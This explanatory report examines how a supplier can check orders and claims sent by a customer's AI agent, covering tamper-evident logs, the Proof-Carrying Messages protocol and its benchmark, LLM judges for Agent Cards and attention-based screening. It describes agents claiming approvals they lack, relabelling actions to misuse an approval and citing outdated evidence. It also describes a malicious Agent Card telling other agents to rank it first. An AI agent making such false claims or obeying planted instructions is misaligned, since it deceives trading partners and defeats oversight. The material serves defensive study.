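However, a dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the supplier one that includes the approval and the car-parts maker's auditor one that omits it. Each log would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat the operator as a trusted third party. Some logs use witnesses, outside parties that sign a new root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen.

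Website certificate logs let a domain's owner notice a certificate it never asked for, but they don't stop an authority from issuing a bad one either. The purchasing director could watch a log of schedule changes in the same way and spot a rise to 14,000 that she hadn't approved. By then, though, the supplier might already have bought the metal.

### Who should write the record

A log preserves a false entry just as well as a true one. If the planning agent can write entry 3 itself, the inclusion proof shows only that the agent wrote it.

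Software companies have the same problem with programs they download. They want to know that a program came from the reviewed code and that nobody added anything during the build. The in-toto framework lets the parties involved sign a statement about each step in making the program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, adds rules about who produces the provenance, the checkable record of where a program came from and how it was made.

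| SLSA build level | Main requirement for the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | It exists |
| 2 | The build platform generates and signs it, instead of the build job it describes |
| 3 | The build job can't reach the signing key or alter the contents, apart from details such as the name of its output |

Without these rules, an attacker who planted a command in a build job could also make the job write a clean record of itself. The planning agent is in the same position as the build job, so the car-parts maker should have a separate approval system write entry 3 after the plant manager has logged in and answered.

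Even level 3 doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the build platform, or a producer that deliberately makes malicious software. In the castings example, the equivalents would be a hacked approval system and a car-parts maker that lies.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a standard from June 2026, extends logging to signed statements about goods of any kind, although its worked examples all concern software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how it works. A firm signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Anyone who trusts the service can check the receipt without contacting it.

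The receipt proves only that the firm made the statement. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". They also advise receivers to refuse any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the receiver trusts, because a firm can register only the statements that suit it. The castings supplier would benefit mainly in a dispute, because the car-parts maker couldn't replace its registered forecast of 14,000 with a more convenient one.

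### Proof-Carrying Messages

The protocol proposed in *PCM*, Proof-Carrying Messages, applies these ideas to the claims that one agent makes to another. Its main component is a separate signing service, which also decides which actions the agent may take and records them in an append-only log. For the castings order, it could work as follows:

1. The planning agent asks to raise C-118 to 14,000 a week. The signing service records this and asks the plant manager.
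2. The plant manager logs in and approves, and the service records the answer.
3. The agent writes its message to the supplier, claims that the plant manager approved, and attaches the three linked records (the proposed action, the question and the answer) with their inclusion proofs.
4. The service signs the whole message. It doesn't judge whether the claims are true.
5. An ordinary program at the supplier checks the signature and the records, using a public key that the supplier stored in advance.

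The supplier's program then gives each claim one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the program gives it | Castings example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | Records that the agent didn't write support the claim | The plant manager approved 14,000 of C-118 |
| Unproven | There is no evidence, or only the agent's own report, or the program can't tell whether a record matches | The agent attaches nothing |
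| Failed | The claim breaks the format rules, the evidence is invalid, or the records don't support the claim | The plant manager approved 11,000 |

One claim that fails a check is enough reason to reject the message, but a claim that is only unproven is not, since an honest sender may have no record to offer. The supplier should then treat the unproven claim as the sender's word and decide whether that is good enough for a 40% increase.

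The protocol separates results that an agent reports about its own work from results that another program records. Suppose the planning agent looks up the demand for C-118 and reports 14,000. The service logs the figure but marks it as the agent's own report, which can never prove a claim. If a separate program does the lookup and reports to the service under its own login, the result counts as independently recorded. The agent can't make its own report count as independent by adding a label, because the service sets the mark according to which login sent the report.

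Independent recording could catch an honest mistake. If the agent had taken 14,000 from a cancelled plan, the separate program's record could show which plan the figure came from. But the current version of the protocol supports only four kinds of claim: that software tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a web address, and that it wrote a particular file. Adding "the current plan calls for 14,000" would require a precise rule for what proves it.

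Approvals are harder to check than they look, because an agent chooses the names of its own actions. It could ask to read a harmless file, name that action "C-118-increase-approved", have the plant manager approve it, and then cite the approval as if it covered the increase. An early draft of the protocol would have accepted this. The current version requires all three linked records, and the receiver can also insist that the approval covers the exact request in the message.

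The supplier still has to decide whether the plant manager had the authority to approve the order. A 40% rise needs the purchasing director's agreement, so the order can be unauthorized even with proof that the plant manager approved it.

### Grants that can only narrow

The protocol uses grants to convey authority. Like macaroons, grants can only become narrower, but no agent holds a key. A named person must approve the exact terms of the first grant, and the signing service must sign every later one.

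Suppose the purchasing director approves orders of up to 12,000 units of part C-118 a week. The planning agent can ask the service to issue the contractor's agent a narrower grant with a limit of 11,000. The service refuses a limit of 13,000. It also refuses a grant that lowers the limit to 11,000 but drops the part number, since the contractor's agent could then order other parts.

The supplier's program checks the whole chain again, in case the service has made a mistake. *PCM* tested this with 11 grants that had valid signatures but that a properly working service would have refused to issue, and the program rejected all of them.

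Nobody can revoke a grant, so the first one lasts at most 24 hours. The purchasing director would have to approve a new grant each day the agent needed one. That's practical for occasional large changes, but tedious for a customer that adjusts its schedule every morning.

### 926 test messages

In a benchmark, the protocol in *PCM* accepted 10 of 712 false messages, rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as unproven. The false messages included invented events, edited records, replayed messages and widened grants. The full set of 926 messages came from running the software with real tests, web requests, file changes and human approvals.

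The benchmark compared this with models of six deployed protocols.

| Protocol | False messages accepted, of 712 | What the model checks |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | Who published the card |
| uAgents | 702 | The sender's signature and the intended receiver |
| RFC 9421 signatures with replay checks | 682 | The sender's signature, the time and the one-time number |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | Whether the attached records are in a known log |
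| Verifiable Intent | 509 | Whether a signed mandate allows the request |
| AP2 | 504 | Whether a signed mandate allows the request |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 | Whether records by another party support each claim |

Signature checks did badly because a dishonest sender can sign a false claim. SCITT receipts caught many forged records but missed cases where a genuine record didn't support the claim. Combining AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 still let 365 false messages through, which suggests that they lack a rule connecting each claim to the right record.

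The comparison is less one-sided than the totals suggest. Bravish Ghosh designed the protocol, built the benchmark and chose the kinds of lie in it. After seeing his own protocol's results, he modelled the six rivals from their specifications instead of running their software. Of the 712 false messages, 450 were about software tests, web addresses or files, which AP2 was never meant to check. The other 262 were about approvals and grants, and the AP2 model accepted 54 of them. Allowing for missing data, the paper's best estimate is about 103. Proof-Carrying Messages accepted none of the 262, so it still did better on the kind of claim that matters most for the castings order.

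Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. In the first run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Six of those cited an approval for something else or for a smaller amount, such as an approval for a $5 refund used to support a $50 one. He fixed this and other faults, added messages and ran the test again, so the final figure measures how well the protocol handles lies he already knew about.

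He had set four targets before the first run, and the final version missed two: accepting no false messages, and proving at least 99% of the honest claims that had independent evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a web server that answered with an error, but the log recorded only that the request had failed.

Checking a message takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim and its evidence is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, which is 7 to 13 times its size without the evidence. The larger burden is on the sender, which has to run the signing service and route its agent's important actions through it.

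The design assumes that the signing service is trustworthy, even if the agent is not. Anyone who steals the service's key can forge messages, grants and records. In the castings example, the car-parts maker would probably run both the agent and the service. The evidence would then protect the supplier from a hijacked or mistaken agent, but not from the car-parts maker.

### When a true record is out of date

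All ten false messages that got through relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a software test run that had passed, but somebody had since changed the code and the tests had failed. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and the sender cited the first version.

These ten were the only messages in the benchmark whose evidence was genuine and complete but out of date, so the protocol missed every lie of this kind. The overall rate of 1.4% is low because the benchmark contained few such lies. They could be much more common in trade, where plans change often. The plant manager may approve 14,000 on Monday and cancel on Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent can still prove that the approval happened.

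*PCM* recommends that receivers set a maximum age for evidence. The supplier could refuse any approval more than a day old, but that wouldn't help if the plant manager changed his mind within the hour. If the supplier knows when the situation last changed, it can refuse any approval given before then. For example, after the car-parts maker announces a new production plan, the supplier should refuse earlier approvals.

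A planned version would make the sender attach every later record from the same session, so the agent couldn't leave out a cancellation. But it would cover only that session, so if the purchasing director cancelled the increase through another agent, the cancellation wouldn't appear. For a large order, the supplier would do better to check the approval system directly to see whether the approval still stands.

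### Comparing 14,000 with other data

Evidence that the supplier finds for itself doesn't depend on the car-parts maker having a signing service. As an invented example, suppose that each car uses two of the castings, so 10,000 castings a week go into 5,000 cars. If real demand is still 10,000, the supplier might find the following:

| Evidence | What the supplier finds | Why a genuine rise could look the same |
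|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | Buyers still register 5,000 of the cars a week, while 14,000 castings would be enough for 7,000 | Production can rise before sales do, for example ahead of a launch |
| Stock | The car-parts maker started the week with 20,000 castings, received 10,000 and still has 20,000, so it used 10,000 | The rise may not have started yet |
| Past orders | Weekly orders have stayed between 9,000 and 11,000 for two years | Any large rise is unusual the first time |
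| Sensor readings | A counter on the assembly line registers 10,000 castings a week | The plant may be about to add a shift |
| A second source | The firm that supplies one seal for each casting has had no increase | The seal firm may not have received its new schedule yet |

None of these findings proves that 14,000 is false, because they describe the present or the past and the message is about the future. Several together would still justify a phone call, especially if the new schedule should already have taken effect, because two weeks of higher production should have changed the assembly-line counter and the stock figures.

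The supplier can learn more by asking for a reason, since it can often check a reason today even when it can't check the forecast. If the reason is "second line reopened", a sensor showing that the line is idle would contradict it. If the reason is a new car model, the carmaker has probably announced it, and the supplier can look for the announcement.

The supplier may already have some of the best evidence in its own yard. Suppose the castings travel in returnable crates of 50. A plant that uses 10,000 castings a week sends back about 200 empty crates, and one that uses 14,000 sends back about 280. A late truck can distort the count, but a message from the car-parts maker's agent can't.

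The right data to check a claim against depends on why the claim is false. If the planning agent misread a row or an attacker hijacked the agent, the supplier would find the true figure of 10,000 by looking directly at the car-parts maker's planning system. If the car-parts maker is lying to reserve capacity, its planning system may contain the lie too, so the supplier needs data from outside that firm, such as car registrations or the supplier's own crate count.

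An ordinary program should collect and compare the figures, since the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied didn't go back to sources on their own. The program can calculate how many cars 14,000 castings would supply, compare that with the registrations, and hold the order if the two differ too much.

### When two sources are really one

A second source adds little if the same mistake or attacker could have affected both. Suppose a false figure gets past a single check 20% of the time. Two independent checks let only 4% of false figures through (0.2 × 0.2). If both checks rely on the same planning table, they fail together, and 20% still get through. If they share a source half the time, the rate is 12%.

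It may not be obvious that two sources share an origin. The car-parts maker's supplier website may show the same figure as its agent because the website copies the agent's output every night. The seal firm may confirm a 40% rise because the same hijacked agent sent it the same false schedule. A trade magazine may report higher production after reading the car-parts maker's press release. Three-way matching has the same weakness when one agent writes all three records.

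To find out whether two sources are independent, the supplier has to trace each one back to the point where somebody counted or decided something. Registrations come from the authorities that license cars, and the crate count comes from the supplier's own staff, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. A sensor reading from the assembly line is independent of the planning system, but perhaps not of the planning agent, which could change the reading if it passes it on. A signature from the machine itself would prevent that if the machine is set up properly, but Dahlmanns and colleagues found that machines often were not.

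### What no log can settle

A log can prove that the car-parts maker forecast 14,000 on 1 September, but not that the forecast was sensible. The planners may have followed every procedure and still been too optimistic about a new model.

Still, an unalterable record of old forecasts lets the supplier measure how reliable those forecasts usually are. If the car-parts maker's forecasts have averaged 1.15 times what it finally took, a forecast of 14,000 suggests actual demand of about 12,200 (14,000 ÷ 1.15). The supplier can make this correction without knowing whether the excess came from optimism or dishonesty. The correction works for ordinary forecasts but could be badly wrong for an unusual one, such as the forecast for a new model's first order.

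A receiver also cannot tell from a log whether a partner's own records are honest. An employee who wants to reserve furnace time can enter 14,000 in the planning system, and the plant manager can approve it knowing it is false. An independent program would then correctly record the figure in the plan, the signing service would correctly record the approval, and the supplier's program would correctly mark the approval as proven. Moving the signing service to an outside company would make records harder to forge, but it would still be recording a false plan.

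An attestation, a signed statement by a party other than the sender, can help if that party has seen the facts for itself. An inspector could visit the plant and sign a statement that the second line was running on 1 September. The supplier would have to trust the inspector, and the statement would become less useful each week.

### Checking claims without giving away business secrets

The car-parts maker may have good evidence and still refuse to send it. Its production plan could reveal a new model, a lost customer or the quantities it buys from the supplier's rivals. The supplier could also use the information in the next price negotiation, for example if it learned that the second line would stop without its castings.

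With selective disclosure, a sender reveals only the parts of a record needed to support a claim. In Proof-Carrying Messages, the log can store a fingerprint of an action instead of its readable details. The fingerprint is computed from those details and a long random number, called a salt. To show that the plant manager approved 14,000 of C-118, the agent reveals the details and salt for that action. The supplier recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the log. The details of the car-parts maker's other actions stay hidden.

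The salt is essential because order quantities are easy to guess. Without it, someone who knew the part number and the format could compute the fingerprint for every quantity from 0 to 100,000 in well under a second and find the one that matched. With a secret 32-byte salt, they would also have to guess the salt, which is impractical.

*PCM* acknowledges that the supplier still learns the approver's name, the times, the names of the tools the agent used and the size of the log. From two messages a week apart, the supplier could work out how many entries the car-parts maker's log had gained. The agent can't take back a detail it has revealed, and the signature lets the supplier prove to others where the detail came from.

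Similarly, a SCITT transparency service can keep only fingerprints of statements and leave the statements themselves with the firms that made them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the remaining data may still reveal the order in which a firm made, signed and uploaded its products.

Selective disclosure also makes outdated evidence harder to detect. A sender that chooses which records to reveal can leave out Wednesday's cancellation, but requiring it to reveal every later record would expose more of its business. The two firms could reduce this conflict by having the approval system answer only whether the approval of 14,000 for C-118 still stands. A signed yes or no with the current time would give the supplier the information it needs about the approval without revealing the rest of the plan.

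To check the demand figure, the firms could give a neutral auditor access to the production plan and to the car-parts maker's orders with other foundries. The auditor would tell the supplier only whether the plan supports buying at least 14,000 castings a week from it. The audit could expose a buyer that had booked the same demand with two foundries, which neither foundry could see from its own books. It would take time and money, so it suits a contract for a new furnace better than a weekly schedule change.

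## When is checking a partner's message worth the cost?

A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost, including the cost of holding up genuine messages. The castings supplier should check a message when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *A*

- *p* is the chance that the message is false.
- *d* is the share of false messages that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss the supplier avoids by catching a false message. It excludes anything the supplier could recover anyway, such as scrap metal, and anything another firm would pay.
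- *c* is the cost of making the check once.
- *f* is the share of genuine messages that the check wrongly stops.
- *A* is the cost of one false alarm, such as a late delivery.

The rule compares average costs, so a firm should be more cautious about a loss that could bankrupt it. The rule also leaves out losses at other firms, which can multiply as a false order moves up the supply chain.

### From a routine reorder to a tenfold order

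Suppose the check is a phone call to a number the supplier already has. It costs $15 in staff time and catches 80% of false messages. It also holds up 2% of genuine ones, because the person who answers isn't sure. The supplier loses $4 on each unneeded casting after melting it down for the metal. These figures and most of those in the table are invented, but the loss for new bank details is the average loss per complaint of business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 figures.

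| Message | Chance it is false | Loss avoided | Cost of a false alarm | Expected saving from a call | Expected cost of a call | A call pays if more than this share is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder of 10,000 castings | 0.1% | $2,000 | $200 | $1.60 | $19 | 1 in 84 |
| Rise from 10,000 to 14,000 | 0.5% | $16,000 | $500 | $64 | $25 | 1 in 510 |
| Rise from 10,000 to 100,000 | 2% | $360,000 | $5,000 | $5,760 | $113 | 1 in 2,500 |
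| New bank details | 1% | $123,000 | $500 | $984 | $25 | 1 in 3,900 |

For the routine reorder, calling has an expected saving of 0.001 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $1.60 and an expected cost of $15 + 0.999 × 0.02 × $200 ≈ $19, so the supplier should accept the order without calling. The loss is small because the car-parts maker will use the extra castings within a week or two.

The tenfold order and the new bank details both justify a call, even if the supplier has greatly overestimated the chance that they are false. The last column is useful because a firm rarely knows that chance but can often judge whether it is above or below 1 in 2,500.

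A good record helps much more with small orders than with large ones. From 1,000 genuine schedule changes, the supplier can infer a limit of 0.3%, well below the 1.2% (1 in 84) at which a call about a routine reorder becomes worthwhile. To show in the same way that a call about a tenfold order isn't worthwhile, the supplier would need about 7,500 genuine tenfold orders, more than any customer will ever send.

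### The case for trusting by default

Calling about every order would cost most firms far more than it saved. C.H. Robinson's agent processes 5,500 orders a day. Checking that many at $15 a call would cost $82,500 a day. If 1 order in 10,000 were false and each false order cost $2,000, the calls could save at most $1,100 a day.

Speed is also a major reason for using agents. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, reports that Flexport's agents manage about 40% of its freight forwarding on their own. An agent that waited for a confirming phone call before every booking would be little faster than a clerk.

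Fraud is probably rare between established partners. The FBI receives few complaints about business email compromise relative to the number of payments US firms make. But those complaints don't include unreported fraud or honest mistakes, which may be more common than fraud. No public figures seem to exist for how often orders between firms are false.

Not checking can also make false messages more likely. An attacker who learns that the castings supplier never questions increases below 20% can send increases of 19%. The supplier could discourage this by calling about a random 1% of routine orders. For a firm with 5,500 orders a day, that would be 55 calls a day, at a cost of $825. If none of the 1,100 orders checked over 20 days were false, the firm could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of its routine orders were false.

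### Nine models as judges of Agent Cards

A program could cheaply screen every message, and the firm could then phone its partner only about suspicious ones. The closest published test of such screening on material from real firms used SECCARD, which checks Agent Cards before an agent acts on them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues designed SECCARD and tested it on the 310 valid cards from their survey of 36.1 million internet domains.

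SECCARD first checks that a card has the required fields. Ordinary program code then checks for warning signs such as hidden characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. Finally, a language model classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a command hidden in the card can at most distort its classification.

To test the judges, two people labelled all 310 cards and settled their ten disagreements by discussion. They classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included a message to other agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". The researchers then compared nine models' judgments with these labels, counting both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted.

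The last two columns of the table apply each model's rates to an invented batch of 10,000 orders, of which 10 are false.

| Judge | Recall (untrusted cards caught) | False-alarm rate (benign cards flagged) | False orders caught, of 10 | Genuine orders flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 8.9 | 500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 8.2 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 8.6 | 1,700 |
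| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 9.6 | 1,490 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 9.6 | 2,590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 10 | 2,840 |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 9.6 | 4,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 10 | 4,570 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 10 | 4,650 |

GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human labels. On the cards, 25 of its 39 warnings were right. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on the orders, it would catch about 9 false orders and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of items that are bad, which was 9% for the cards and is 0.1% for the orders.

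A screen with so many false alarms can still be worth using. If GPT-5.5 flagged an order, the chance that the order was false would rise from 0.1% to 1.8%, above the 1.2% at which a call about a routine reorder is worth its cost. The supplier would make about 510 calls instead of 10,000 and expose about seven of the ten false orders. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rates, the supplier would find almost as many with fewer than 80 calls.

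These rates come from cards, so the supplier shouldn't expect the same results for orders. A judge can recognise a boast or a hidden command in a card's text, but it can't tell from an order's text whether a figure of 14,000 is false. GPT-5.5's recall is also uncertain because there were only 28 untrusted cards, and the result is consistent with a true rate from about 73% to 96%.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also planted ten kinds of attack in copies of 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, which had caught 27 of the 28 untrusted real cards, caught only 33.7% of the altered ones. Scoring was stricter in this test, which counted an altered card as caught only if the judge labeled it malicious rather than suspicious. Even so, a firm should test a judge on the kind of message it will screen, including messages the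 firm knows to be false.

### Reading trust from a model's attention

Another approach uses a model's internal activity instead of its stated verdict. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, call their version A-Trust. It relies on attention heads, the parts of a language model that weigh how relevant each earlier token is to the next prediction. A-Trust works in four steps:

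1. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the task and the incoming message.
2. A program measures how much weight each attention head gives to the message and averages the results across the model's layers. This produces 32 numbers.
3. Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the chance that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
4. The system blocks the message if any of the six estimates is above a set limit. If the estimate for falsehood is borderline, another model searches the web first.

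The researchers trained the classifiers on messages that each had exactly one of these faults. They then tested A-Trust on teams of agents that answered questions or wrote code while an attacker altered messages or corrupted an agent. A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages from runs without an attack. GPT-4o caught 50% to 68% when asked to rate the messages. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.71 for GPT-4o.

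In one test, an attacker tried to make a team refuse to answer physics questions. The attack worked 94.6% of the time without A-Trust and 23.5% with it. Attacks that introduced errors were harder to stop. In the same team, one such attack raised the error rate from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust lowered it only to 49.1%.

He and colleagues also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions looked untrustworthy. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But the rule wouldn't catch a customer's agent that sends hundreds of genuine orders and then a single false one.

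A-Trust would probably do little against a false castings order, which can be logical, relevant, clear and well written. Of its six estimates, only the one for falsehood addresses the main problem, and it is the weakest. Without web search, it caught 91% of false statements but also flagged 33% of messages without a factual error. A web search wouldn't help much either, because the car-parts maker's demand isn't on the web. He et al. discuss attackers who know about A-Trust and try to evade it, but didn't test any.

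### Caps, delays, staged commitment and sign-off

If a false quantity can pass a screen, the supplier also needs measures that reduce the loss from a false message even when nobody can tell it is false.

| Measure | If the tenfold order is false | If the tenfold order is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12,000 a week without approval | The supplier makes 2,000 extra castings and loses $8,000 instead of $360,000 | The other 88,000 castings wait for approval |
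| Two-day hold | The supplier loses nothing if somebody notices in time, and $360,000 otherwise | Production starts two days late |
| Staged commitment | The supplier loses only what it has spent by the time somebody notices | Production is on time if each confirmation arrives on time |
| Human sign-off | The result depends on what the person knows or finds out | The order waits for the person |

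An order cap is the least burdensome of these, because it delays only unusual orders and an ordinary program can enforce it. Foley & Lardner recommend limits on value, volume and routing changes, beyond which an agent has to ask a person. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises advice to the US government from companies and other organisations. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued for at least one fixed control outside the model. Another filing cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

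A delay helps only if somebody might notice the error, so the supplier should notify a person at the car-parts maker when the hold begins. If that person has a 30% chance each day of noticing a false order, a two-day hold catches 51% of false orders (1 − 0.7²) and a five-day hold catches 83%. A hold suits a change of bank details particularly well, because the supplier can usually wait a few days for its money, whereas a payment to a thief may be gone within hours.

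Staged commitment means taking the most easily reversed steps first. For the tenfold order, the supplier could reserve furnace time, which might cost $500 to cancel, and then buy metal, which it might resell at a loss of $27,000. It would start casting only after the car-parts maker had confirmed the order through another channel. A false order would then cost at most $27,500. The method doesn't work for actions that can't be split or reversed, such as sending a file of confidential drawings.

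Human sign-off can catch errors that no program would. For example, a person may know that the customer's second line is closed. But people who have to approve too much stop paying attention. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* compares constant approval requests to repeated login prompts, which people accept just to make them stop, and recommends reserving sign-off for rare steps with serious consequences. A reviewer who receives 500 false alarms for every 9 real ones could easily start approving everything.

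The agent's explanation can also mislead the reviewer. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns that confident, polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions. The reviewer should see the original message, the customer's past orders and the consequences of a wrong decision, as well as the agent's summary.

The supplier can combine these measures. It could accept orders up to the cap, call about anything above it, and commit in stages while it waits for an answer. If the customer supports proof-carrying messages, they could replace the call for claims about approvals.

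### What NIST, OWASP and RAND advise

Official guidance focuses on identity, permissions and message security. In an August 2026 post, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. The agency is still working out the details. Its February paper on agents' identity drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November, NIST (2026) published a draft list of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

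One proposal in the February paper comes closer to the supplier's problem. Booth and colleagues suggested tracking where an agent's input data came from and using this to decide which actions the agent may take. A firm could then let its agent act on a figure from its own warehouse scanner but require a call to confirm the same figure if it came from a customer's email.

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. According to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, OWASP's remedies for insecure communication include signed messages, protection against replayed messages, and connections in which both sides prove their identity.

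RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* gives six principles, taken from a software consultancy: check identities, limit permissions, encrypt data, keep audit logs, protect messages from alteration, and trust nothing merely because it comes from inside the network. *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, a guide from the cloud provider AWS, adds automatic cut-offs to stop failures from spreading and continuous comparison with normal behaviour. This comparison could flag an order ten times the usual size even if its signature was valid.

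The decision rule supports most of this advice. Checking a signature by program costs almost nothing and rarely stops a genuine message, so firms should do it every time. But none of these six principles covers whether the contents of a correctly signed order are true. Checking that often takes a person's time, and each firm has to decide when the check is worth it.

### Who bears the loss

A firm has less reason to check a message if someone else will pay for the mistake. In the example of a rise to 14,000, a $25 call saves the supplier $64 on average. If the trading-partner agreement makes the car-parts maker pay 90% of the cost of any surplus it orders by mistake, the call saves the supplier only $6.40. The supplier then has no financial reason to make the call, although it would still save the two firms $64 between them.

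US courts have considered who should pay when a message comes from a partner's hijacked account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer had agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another. A hacker who had broken into the email account of the seller's sales manager sent the buyer false payment instructions. The buyer wired about $736,000 to the hacker and collected the cars, and the seller sued for the price.

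A trial judge ruled for the seller because it had never received the money. The appeals court reversed the ruling and ordered a trial on whether each firm had taken ordinary care, so that the loss could be divided according to fault. The seller might have protected its email account better, and the buyer might have phoned to confirm the instructions. Dividing the loss this way gives both firms a reason to be careful. But the decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind other courts.

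Insurance can shift the loss again. In the American Tooling Center case, the same appeals court held that the company's insurer had to cover it.

#### Payment orders to a bank

US rules are more precise about payment orders that a thief sends to a bank in a customer's name. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, the bank and the customer can agree on a security procedure for verifying payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if it never authorised the payment. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's own people or systems. If the procedure wasn't reasonable, the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment.

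To decide what is reasonable, courts consider factors such as the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments. Under amendments from 2022, which many states have adopted, requiring a payment order to come from a known email address, phone number or internet address isn't a security procedure by itself. The same logic applies to an order for castings, because a familiar sender is weak evidence that the customer authorised it.

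Two cases show how these rules reward checking. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a construction company's login details to withdraw about $589,000 over several days. The bank's software flagged the payments as unusually risky, but the bank let them through without telling the company. An appeals court held that the bank's procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a customer lost $440,000 after declining a procedure that required two people to approve each payment, and the court ruled for the bank.

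These rules wouldn't have helped the buyer of the Ford Explorers, because it had authorised its own payment. A firm may be in the same position if it gave its AI agent permission to make payments and the agent accepts false bank details. Article 4A also doesn't cover orders for goods, so the castings supplier has to rely on its contract and general commercial law.

#### Orders and statements from automated agents

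Firms generally can't escape responsibility by blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The car-parts maker would probably also fail if it argued that its agent, not the company, had ordered 14,000 castings.

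A firm may have to honour an absurd price that its software accepted. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, but Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the trading program always responded to the same input in the same way. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input, so it isn't clear how courts would apply this reasoning to such an agent.

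Blycha and colleagues argue that current agent protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They propose registering agents and linking each one to a legally responsible person or company. This would help most with strangers and long chains of agents, whereas the castings supplier already has a contract with the car-parts maker and knows whom to sue.

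The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts made by programs, also gives partners a reason to carry out the checks they agree on. If two firms agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that firm can avoid the effect of a faulty message that the other would have caught by following it too. A supplier that had agreed to call about large increases, but didn't, might be unable to hold the car-parts maker to a mistaken 14,000.

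If the supplier's own agent misread a correct order, the supplier might try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor. Foley & Lardner warn that standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, which may be just a year's subscription, and exclude losses such as surplus stock. They advise manufacturers to negotiate realistic caps and to state who is responsible for validating data.

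The two firms could write the decision rule into their trading-partner agreement. The supplier would have to call about any increase above 20%, and the car-parts maker would have to have someone available to check the plan and answer within four hours. If that person confirmed a wrong figure, the car-parts maker would pay for the surplus. If the supplier hadn't called, it would bear the loss.
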